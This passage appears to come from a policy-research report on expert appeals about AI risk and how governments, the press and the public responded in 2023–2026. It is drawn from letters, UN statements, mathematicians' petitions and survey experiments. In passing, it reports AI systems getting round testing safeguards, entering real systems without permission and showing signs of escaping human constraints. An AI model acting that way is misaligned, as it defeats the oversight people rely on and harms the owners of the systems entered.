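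The signers gave two reasons. First, AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. Second, "leading scientists and executives" were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. A Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is slightly more specific, citing warnings in "recent weeks" by researchers, experts and the heads of the largest American AI companies. That description fits Amodei's essay but not the famous statements of 2023 and 2025. The press release also repeats Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks now facing humanity, along with the climate and inequality.

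The leaders' demands were weaker than the reasons they gave for them. They called on companies to adopt safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", although only governments can make testing mandatory across the industry. They called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain thresholds of capability. They promised no money and set no date. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, listed what he thought was missing: licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives, a halt to AI systems that improve themselves, and exclusion from the market for companies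 that fail basic safety requirements. Any of the signers could have begun work on most of these measures in their own countries.

Which countries did not sign the call matters more than its wording. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he hoped to broker a global agreement through Britain's coming presidency of the G20. But almost all the companies whose models worried the signers are American or Chinese.

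On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming. He also said that people had to be careful and that his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day, Guterres had asked the leading countries to share information about new safety risks, and had called for a multilateral framework to manage them and for the "responsible pacing" of AI. "Pacing" is an unusual word for a diplomat, and he may well have taken it from Altman and Amodei, who had been using it that month.

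The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council at a session organised by France. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Few earlier appeals had been made so directly to the people they were meant to persuade, but the Council's most powerful member had given its answer the day before.

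### Paris, New York and Beijing in November

France launched its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Fewer governments signed than in September, but some of the companies that would have to change their behaviour did. Outsiders will at least be able to check whether the companies send the alerts.

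On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had asked for a framework in September, but without a time limit. The new deadline falls after his term ends on 31 December 2026. The same day, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted an American congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to issue warnings before Congress regulated the industry.

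In November Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to a post on the website LessWrong, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). No document shows where the idea came from, but it had respected advocates in China, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Earlier that month China's economic planning agency had said the country would speed up AI legislation, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety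 valve'* (2026).

In Nathan Sears's terms, the essay presented AI as a threat to everyone, while Trump and Johnson presented the threat as a rival getting AI first. An essay in a party journal does not bind the Chinese government, and China had not signed the September Call either. Still, American opponents of regulation mainly cite competition with China, an argument that would weaken if Beijing adopted strict rules.

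### The policy window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, developed the policy window model in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing officials, lobbyists and researchers in health and transport policy. He described three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and drop those that are too expensive or impractical. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. A window opens when a change in problems or politics lets people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs join all three streams. It soon closes because the public loses interest, the government does something and considers the matter settled, or a new administration arrives.

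Britain in 2023 fits the model well. ChatGPT and the warnings drew attention to a problem, and specialists had an inexpensive proposal ready for a public laboratory to test models. Sunak wanted a field in which Britain could lead, and a summit and an institute would put little burden on a powerful industry. No window opened for regulation, because Sunak had ruled it out on principle. In the United States, a window opened in 2023 and closed with the election of November 2024, and whatever Biden had done by executive order ended with his presidency.

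In September 2026, Washington had the problem and policy streams but lacked the political one. The problem was front-page news and there were at least three bipartisan bills, but the president and the Speaker were both opposed. Among the signers of the Call for Control, the policy stream was the weak one. They agreed that there was a problem and were willing to act together, but the most ambitious proposal ready for them was to "explore" an institution.

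Kingdon also found from his interviews that presidents, members of Congress and their appointees largely decide which subjects get attention, while academics and other specialists have more influence over the proposals that officials then choose from. Most of the AI appeals tried to influence which subjects get attention, where outsiders usually have little power. The one-sentence statement of 2023 did unusually well at this, perhaps because company heads had signed it. But when its organisers wanted a law, they had to take the usual role of specialists and help write a bill in California.

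The model is hard to test in hindsight, because anyone can identify a policy window after a law has passed. Britain's G20 presidency is a fairer test, because its date is already known and Burnham has announced his aim. Based on evidence from late 2026, the model would predict a declaration but no binding agreement unless American politics change first.

### Incidents, capability, lobbying and opinion

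Expert warnings are only one possible cause of what governments did in 2026. The other candidates are also strong, the most obvious being the incidents. The signers of the Call for Control put the incidents first, and one of their demands, shared reporting of serious incidents, responds directly to them. The incidents also prompted some of the warnings, as ChatGPT had in 2023, so the Call could have come after the warnings even if they did little to cause it.

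The models' growing abilities may have been enough by themselves to prompt action in Washington. Trump signed his order in June, before OpenAI's disclosure in July and Amodei's essay in September, so neither can have caused it. Roytburg reports that the Trump administration also delayed the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, so officials who dismiss talk of extinction may still worry about what a particular system can do.

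Executives have lobbied both for and against restrictions. They got one voluntary measure shortened in May, and in September some of them asked the Security Council for oversight. The Call puts "scientists and executives" in the same sentence, which makes it hard to separate people with no stake in the industry from people who run it. A government that listened only to the company heads would have produced the same text.

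Public opinion is harder to assess from official documents than from polls and experiments. It cannot explain every signature on the Call, since the governments of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed and have little to fear from voters. A better predictor is whether a country is home to the leading developers, as the two countries that host them had not signed.

The table shows which papers could separate these causes.

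| Possible cause | Where to look | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert warnings | Drafts of the Call, and ministers' briefings | A demand that enters the draft after an appeal and in its words |
| Incidents | The first messages between Oslo and Helsinki | Work on the Call that began after July's disclosure and before Amodei's essay |
| Visible capability | Security agencies' tests and assessments | A decision soon after such a test, with no incident in between |
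| Company lobbying | Successive drafts, meeting diaries, lobbying registers | A clause that changes after a company asks for it |
| Public opinion | Party polling and political advice to ministers | Advisers who give voters' fears as the reason to act |

So far, only the row on lobbying has good evidence, which is the cut from 90 days to 30. In the Call, the demand most worth tracing is for an institution that would convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Dozens of groups had proposed most of the ideas in the text, but this one is specific enough to trace to a source. If it came from a particular report or letter that an official in Oslo or Helsinki had on file before the drafting began, that would be the best evidence yet that an AI appeal shaped a joint text by heads of government.

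Neither the warnings nor the incidents would probably have moved governments to act on their own, though nobody has yet checked the records. Scientists had warned for years about systems that escape control, and most governments had responded with speeches and institutes. The break-in gave ministers an example to cite, and the earlier warnings helped them see it as worse than a lapse in one company's security. American presidential papers will be of little help soon, because the public cannot request them until five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump means 2034 at the earliest. Norwegian records are more promising, because ministries there publish registers of the letters they send and receive. Anyone may ask to see the documents, though officials can withhold some that concern foreign relations.

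## How the press, other scientists and officials answered

An appeal to governments also reaches journalists and other scientists. Journalists largely decide how many people hear of it and what they think it was about, and other scientists often publish objections within days.

### What journalists made of the warnings

Researchers have studied press coverage of AI in general more closely than coverage of any single letter, so the evidence on the two famous texts of 2023 is mostly indirect. In "What they're not telling you about ChatGPT" (2023), Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins analysed 671 headlines about AI that British news sites published from January to May 2023, a period that includes the pause letter. They grouped the headlines into themes as they read, without preset categories. The largest theme was "impending danger", with more than a third of the headlines. But headlines tend to be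 more dramatic than the articles below them, and the study cannot show how many of the headlines about danger the letter prompted.

"Landscape of Generative AI in Global News" (2024), by Lu Xian and colleagues, found calmer coverage in 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023. The researchers used one program to sort the articles into topics, which they labelled by hand, and another to rate the tone. Coverage rose sharply around major product releases and policy debates, then fell again. The tone was mostly neutral or positive, and least favourable in articles on regulation and security. Although the warnings got striking headlines, most reporting on AI did not treat it as a danger.

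Company heads also get into the news more easily than academics. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published over eight months in 2018. Nearly 60 per cent were about companies' products, announcements or projects, and a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. This may help explain why a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of three laboratories received so much coverage.

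Maxwell and Jules Boykoff coded a random sample of 636 climate articles, published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, for how they treated the human contribution to warming. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were causing warming and the view that natural variation could explain it, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first. Maxwell Boykoff later found that this false balance had almost disappeared from such newspapers by 2006. Emissions kept rising, so better coverage was not enough to change policy. The Decoder's *the ai pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* similarly says that the pause letter made headlines but did not slow the industry.

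### The charge of self-interest

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He thought lobbyists were using the fear to argue for licences that would burden smaller developers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same accusation that week. Geoffrey Hinton replied that his departure from Google did not fit the idea of a corporate conspiracy.

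That is a good answer for Hinton, but not for everyone on the lists. Elon Musk signed the pause letter, which appeared 13 days after he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Sam Altman signed the sentence on extinction, yet *TIME* reported a few weeks later that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category. The critics had interests too, since Meta was giving its models away and licensing might have stopped that. A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true.

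Official appointment does not remove the suspicion either, as Ahmed's report on the UN's AI panel showed.

### The mathematicians' letter to the Royal Society

On 16 September 2026, four days after Dario Amodei's essay, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society wrote an *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the Society's president. They expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and what it meant for humanity and civilisation. Their warning was hard to dismiss as marketing, because they also stated, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies."

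The signers argued from what they had seen in their own subject. They wrote that in three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions, according to *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026). The rest of their argument appears in *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (Kovalenko, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the news report. They pointed to an OpenAI model's result on the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had worked on for some 90 years. They thought AI might well overtake human mathematicians fairly soon. If it could improve this fast in mathematics, they argued, it might do so in cyberattacks, the control of autonomous weapons, the design of biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. They warned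 that by the time the danger was obvious to everyone, it would be too late to respond.

The signers wanted the Society to say publicly that this was an emergency and to use its authority to convince the government and the media. The organisers opened a second version, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), to the rest of the profession. Times Higher Education reported that the total had reached almost 200 by the next day, and Luckhurst later counted another 500 endorsements.

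Ben Green, a professor at Oxford, explained in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) why mathematicians in particular should speak. He had noticed that people responded to reports of existential risk by asking whether they had heard it all before, or whether it was only hype from AI companies. He wrote that mathematicians could see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development was worrying.

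Mathematicians had been slow to believe the companies. In June 2026 more than 150 professors had backed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). New results made that advice out of date within months. A warning from a profession that had so recently been sceptical is more convincing than one from people who had always expected AI to succeed.

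The rule against ties to industry kept Terence Tao, one of the most famous living mathematicians, from signing the letter. He is a member of the Society, but he had worked with the AI industry on various projects. He published Green's explanation on his own blog and added that he supported the letter. A rule like this excludes many of the people who know the newest systems best. Its scope also depends on what counts as "significant" involvement, because many mathematicians have used unreleased models or received free access without being on a company's payroll.

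The rule dealt with only one kind of interest. Mathematicians may also want AI to slow down because it threatens their own work, whether or not it threatens humanity. They could confirm that the models had become very good at mathematics, but they had no special knowledge of whether the same models could help somebody make a weapon or might escape human control. Luckhurst notes that the letter followed AI executives' warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade. The mathematicians had no independent way to check that figure.

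### What the Royal Society did

Nurse is not known to have replied publicly, though he may have answered privately, and there is no sign that the Society declared an emergency. It did host a meeting, "Mathematics in the age of AI", on 29 October. Green and his Oxford colleague Jonathan Keating organised it, and about 300 people attended at the Society's London headquarters while at least 700 more followed online. Luckhurst doubts that the signers had a conference in mind.

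On 16 November the Society published a summary note. *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the American blog Number 10, which is unconnected with Downing Street, reproduces the Society's description of the event. According to that description, speakers discussed how AI can find and check proofs, why human understanding still matters, and what the changes mean for publishing, recognition, research culture and young researchers. It mentions no emergency or danger to humanity.

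The meeting may not have been a response to the letter. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* says that Green and Keating convened it in response to "recent events in the world of maths". Green told the audience that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat". The Society gave its Fellows a platform, and attention is the only effect that anyone can document.

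The Society had mentioned existential risk before. In 2023, after the Bletchley summit, it joined three other British academies in calling for systems to deal with both AI's immediate effects and longer-term concerns about existential risk, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. Declaring an emergency would have been a much bigger step, because the Society would have had to say that existential risk was no longer a long-term concern.

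### The Fields medallists' declaration

Five days before the letter to Nurse, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". AI researchers use "misalignment" for a system whose goals differ from what people want, but Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* explains that the medallists meant a conflict between the technology industry and their discipline. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

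The declaration was about the future of mathematics, but not every headline made that clear. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости (RIA Novosti) titled its report *Ведущие математики мира написали открытое письмо об опасности ИИ* (2026), or "The world's leading mathematicians have written an open letter on the danger of AI". The agency explained in its summary that the danger was to mathematics, but anyone who saw only the headline could have taken the declaration for another warning of a danger to humanity.

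By 18 September the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). That was over ten times as many as the Royal Society letter eventually gathered. The medallists were more famous as a group, which probably helped. Mathematicians could also judge the declaration from their own experience, without forming a view on weapons or extinction.

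Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and solve problems to that end. He thought the declaration could be read as saying that only the second attitude was right, and he did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. He also worried that the profession might become bitterly divided.

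Gowers expected readers to question his motives, so he listed his connections to OpenAI. He had contacts there, early access to some of its models and free use of others, but the company had never paid him. He added that AI's success had removed one of the main reasons for his research group, which studies how people find proofs so that computers can do the same.

Others were less sympathetic. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well", because mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding or a valid proof. In *Letter to young mathematicians*, Slijepcevic (2026) saw a sense of loss in the recent letters and declarations, and sometimes an instinct to go back to how things were. Slijepcevic teaches in Zagreb and runs a company, and disclosed that he wrote the piece with Anthropic's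 Claude. Both men's arguments concern what mathematics is for, so readers can assess them without trusting the writers. The organisers of the Royal Society letter might still have considered the two men's commercial ties disqualifying.

### Present harms

The best-known objection to the pause letter came from four researchers whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had warned about large language models in a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March 2023 they wrote that the letter's organisers had ignored harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems, and thought talk of powerful digital minds distracted from the people responsible.

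When the one-sentence statement drew similar criticism, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replied that societies can manage several risks at once. Readers apparently can too, since experiments have found little sign that such warnings make them care less about present harms. A summit has less room for both. Before the Bletchley meeting, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals told Rishi Sunak that he had shut out the workers and communities AI would affect most. They were right that the guest list favoured companies and governments. But legislation can cover both, as the EU's AI Act does with rules on hiring software and facial recognition as well as on the most powerful models.

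### Missing measures

Kovalenko points out that the letter to Nurse contained no plan for regulating AI and no call for a moratorium. Critics had said the same of the 2023 sentence, but the mathematicians had a better defence than Hendrycks because they had asked one named person for one thing, and outsiders can see whether he did it. However, if Nurse had declared an emergency, ministers would still have had to find out elsewhere what to do.

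### Repeated alarms

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon published the classic case against repeated warnings, a *Science* article subtitled "An Oversupply of False Bad News". His main target was Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Also in 1980, the two men bet on the prices of five metals, which Ehrlich expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich had to pay Simon because all five were cheaper in real terms by 1990.

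False alarms can do harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the storms and places. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

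Most existential warnings are hard to check, unlike tornado warnings, which everyone can judge within an hour or so. If Toby Ord is right that the risk is one in six over a century, and it is spread evenly, the chance of getting through the first 30 years safely is about 95 per cent. Three quiet decades would be almost as likely if Ord were right as if there were no danger, so they barely count against his estimate. A baseless warning can go unrefuted for decades for the same reason. Experts who want to keep their credibility can add shorter-term predictions that could prove wrong, as Ehrlich did when he accepted the bet.

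### Signatures as evidence

The novelist Michael Crichton, who had trained as a doctor, attacked appeals to consensus in a 2003 lecture at Caltech. He said that consensus was the business of politics and that science needed only one investigator with reproducible results. One of his main examples was the campaign over nuclear winter. Campaigners can also easily collect signatures for a mistaken view. The Oregon Petition, which claimed that there was no convincing evidence of dangerous human-made warming, gathered more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with science degrees.

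Crichton's argument works better for scientists than for ministers, who cannot repeat the experiments and have to decide whom to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman concluded in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is at least partly independent of the first's. If a thousand people sign because they trust Hinton, their signatures add little to his. By this standard, the 42 mathematicians' agreement was much stronger evidence about AI's mathematical ability than about the danger to civilisation.

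### Scientists as campaigners

Some scientists think it is a mistake to sign appeals at all. The climate scientist Tamsin Edwards wrote in *The Guardian* in 2013 that advocacy by her colleagues had damaged trust in their science, and that they should not promote particular policies. In her view, research can show what a policy is likely to do, but choosing one also depends on politics, economics and values. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, answered that nobody is free of values and that scientists should state theirs openly. Experiments suggest that the public tolerates a good deal of advocacy, though scientists do lose trust when they endorse certain policies.

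Edwards's rule would have allowed the sentence on extinction, which recommends no policy, but not the pause letter or a call to prohibit superintelligence. Scientists who follow the rule therefore tend to write the kind of vague text that other critics complain about.

### Official doubts and powerful interests

Officials rarely publish their objections to an appeal. The 2023 note by Policy Horizons Canada is a partial exception. It attributed the rise of existential risk as an idea to its prominent backers and reported growing scepticism about some of them. Six months earlier the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been among the largest donors to work on existential risk. The note's criticism is mostly of the people promoting the idea, and a danger can be real even if some of those who warn about it are disreputable. The unit still took AI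 seriously, and in a 2024 report it listed AI that develops too fast for society to keep up among its ten most serious possible disruptions.

Other officials react with alarm. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) reports that a letter from leading AI safety experts frightened the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, when he received it on 29 November 2026. The Danish report also describes his government's AI policy as more lenient than the rest of Europe's. Nobody can yet say whether the letter will change that policy.

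Researchers who study climate policy doubt that more alarm would help. In a 2021 review, Isak Stoddard and 22 colleagues examined nine possible explanations for why three decades of warnings and negotiations had failed to bring emissions down. These included the fossil fuel industry, economic models and people's ways of life, and the team found that power, including that of vested interests, played a part in all nine. Robert Brulle found that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying the US Congress on climate from 2000 to 2016, and that industries such as fossil fuels, transport and electricity outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

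The climate record shows that governments can fully accept a warning and still not act on it. Vested interests explain much of the delay, but voters also resist paying. In December 2018 the French government dropped a planned fuel tax rise after weeks of mass protests. Corporate interests can also change, as DuPont's did over CFCs once regulation looked likely.

In 2021, Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White, researchers in Australia and New Zealand, argued that governments already had all the evidence they needed and proposed that climate scientists stop work on further assessments until governments acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change nevertheless began its next assessment in 2023.

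## Experiments and surveys on the public and on officials

Critics of expert appeals say that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms and that scientists lose trust when they campaign. Defenders assume that a long list of experts persuades people. Researchers can test such claims by showing a message to some people, chosen at random, and comparing their answers with those of people who did not see it. The comparison shows what people would have thought without the message, which case histories do not. But most of these experiments measure opinions a few minutes after one short message, and few involve anyone in government.

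### Telling people that scientists agree

A consensus message states how many experts agree on a claim. An open letter with hundreds of signatures does something similar, though less precisely. Most experiments on such messages concern climate change, and *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports the most international of them. The researchers recruited 10,527 people through social media and asked what share of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The average guess was 85 per cent, 12 points too low. One group then read that 97 per cent agree. A second group read the same message and another stating that 88 per cent agree that climate change is a crisis, while a control group read neither.

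The researchers report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, often use Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same but corrects a slight bias in small samples. Both allow comparisons between studies that used different scales.

The 27-country study cites earlier meta-analyses that put the effect of consensus messages at *g* = 0.56 for beliefs about what scientists think, and at 0.09 to 0.12 for people's own attitudes. If people's guesses about scientists have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a *g* of 0.56 means that the message raised the average guess by about 11 points. If worry about the climate has a standard deviation of 1.5 on a seven-point scale, a *g* of 0.10 means a rise of 0.15 of a point. Assuming the answers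 also follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message would score higher than 71 per cent of the control group in the first example and 54 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

Read in the same way, the simpler message in the 27-country experiment had these effects:

| What the researchers measured | Effect (*d*) | Share of the control group that the average reader of the message would outscore |
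|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message corrected a factual mistake quite well, but the further a view was from that fact, the less the message changed it. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, found a similar pattern. A single message had an effect of 0.55 on what people thought scientists believed and 0.12 on what people believed themselves.

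The longer message is more like an expert appeal because it adds that 88 per cent of the experts consider the situation a crisis. It did no more than the simpler message to increase worry, belief in a crisis or support for action. This may be because participants had already guessed, on average, that 84 per cent of experts saw a crisis, so they had little to learn. The researchers also suggest that 88 per cent may not be high enough to impress people.

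Neither message backfired among people on the political right or people who distrusted climate scientists. These groups corrected their estimates more than others did, mainly because they had started further from the truth. Other researchers have worried about reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is pushing them. According to Rode (2022), a 2019 study found that reactance to consensus messages lowered support for climate policy but did not establish the messages' total effect on support.

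The 27-country sample was not representative. Two thirds of the participants had a degree, four fifths lived in cities, and the Lebanese sample had nine people. The message has less to correct in people who are already well informed, so it might have a larger effect in the general population.

### From belief to support for action

Whether appeals increase support for action matters most in judging them, and the evidence is mixed. The 27-country study found weak evidence against any direct effect on support, with a plausible range from −0.03 to 0.08. One of the earlier meta-analyses it cites, which covered several kinds of climate message, found no effect on support. However, *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which pools nine studies with 12,975 participants, found that consensus messages increase support for public action.

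The results conflict less than they seem to. According to the gateway belief model, a message changes what people think scientists believe. That changes their own beliefs and worry, which then change their support for action. The effect shrinks at every step. If, for illustration, the message raises perceived agreement by 0.5 standard deviations, and 0.3 of each change passes on to the next step, support rises by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.045 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 7,750 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect this small directly, and the 27-country study had about 3,500 per group.

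The calculation assumes that the change in people's estimates of scientific agreement caused the later changes. Random assignment shows that the message changed those estimates, but it can't confirm this assumption. People who are open to one new idea may simply be open to others. Even if the model is right, one message moves the average reader's support very little. Repeating it costs almost nothing, but the researchers expect diminishing returns.

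### Public opinion on the 2023 AI statement

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys that quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction word for word and asked people whether they agreed. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. In 2024 about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed.

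The first figure suggests that the statement was popular, but respondents did not have to say what they would give up to reduce the risk, or rank it against concerns such as hospitals and wages. The Cold War surveys on nuclear war showed how much such a ranking matters.

Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, used the same sentence in surveys at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Among them, agreement that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent.

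Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change, because participants chose from seven ranges and a few people moving up one range could raise the median by 20 points. The average rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 participants gave the same answer as before. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

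The study had no control group and didn't check whether the changes lasted, and one of its authors gave the talk. People who choose to attend a talk with that title also differ from the general public. The study does suggest that an hour of argument affects newcomers more than people who already know the arguments. The climate researchers found the same pattern with much shorter messages.

An honest consensus message about AI would also have to differ from the one about climate. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question about extinction, without the assumption about companies. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their average 16 per cent. Most evidently did not dismiss the danger, but no figure like the 97 per cent used for climate expresses their view. A list of signatures does not solve this problem, because readers see how many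 experts signed but not how many declined or never saw the text.

### Extinction and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

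The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Participants in every group of the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 of a point lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result was just short of the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment did not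 replicate the finding, as the difference was close to zero and in the other direction.

These experiments answer the critics only in part. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, points out that the results do not show what happens to institutional agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. Testing the critics' claim about institutions would require data from budgets and meeting agendas rather than survey responses to headlines.

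### Fear with and without a remedy

Many people involved in AI campaigns now doubt that extinction is the best subject to lead with. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, because people avoid thoughts of death, struggle to grasp exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. From their own message tests and other evidence, they conclude that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Philip Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI and so has a practical interest in learning what works. But a campaign that succeeds in raising concern about jobs may lead only to laws about jobs, which could do little about the danger its organisers fear most.

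Health researchers have much more evidence on fear. "Appealing to Fear" (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the danger.

A 1965 experiment at Yale shows how practical that advice can be. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave students frightening or milder leaflets about tetanus and urged them all to get vaccinated. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and were asked to plan when they would go. About 28 per cent of these students got the injection, compared with 3 per cent of those who had only read a leaflet. The more frightening leaflet made students more willing to be vaccinated but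 did not increase the number who went to the clinic.

No published experiment appears to have compared warnings about human extinction that include a remedy with warnings that don't. The health studies may not apply to such warnings, because a student can decide alone to get a tetanus injection, but no single voter can stop a nuclear war or an AI company. The health studies do fit the case histories, in which Berg's letter asked officials to set up a committee and the World Scientists' Warnings recommended more measures than any one body could adopt.

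### Trust when scientists take sides

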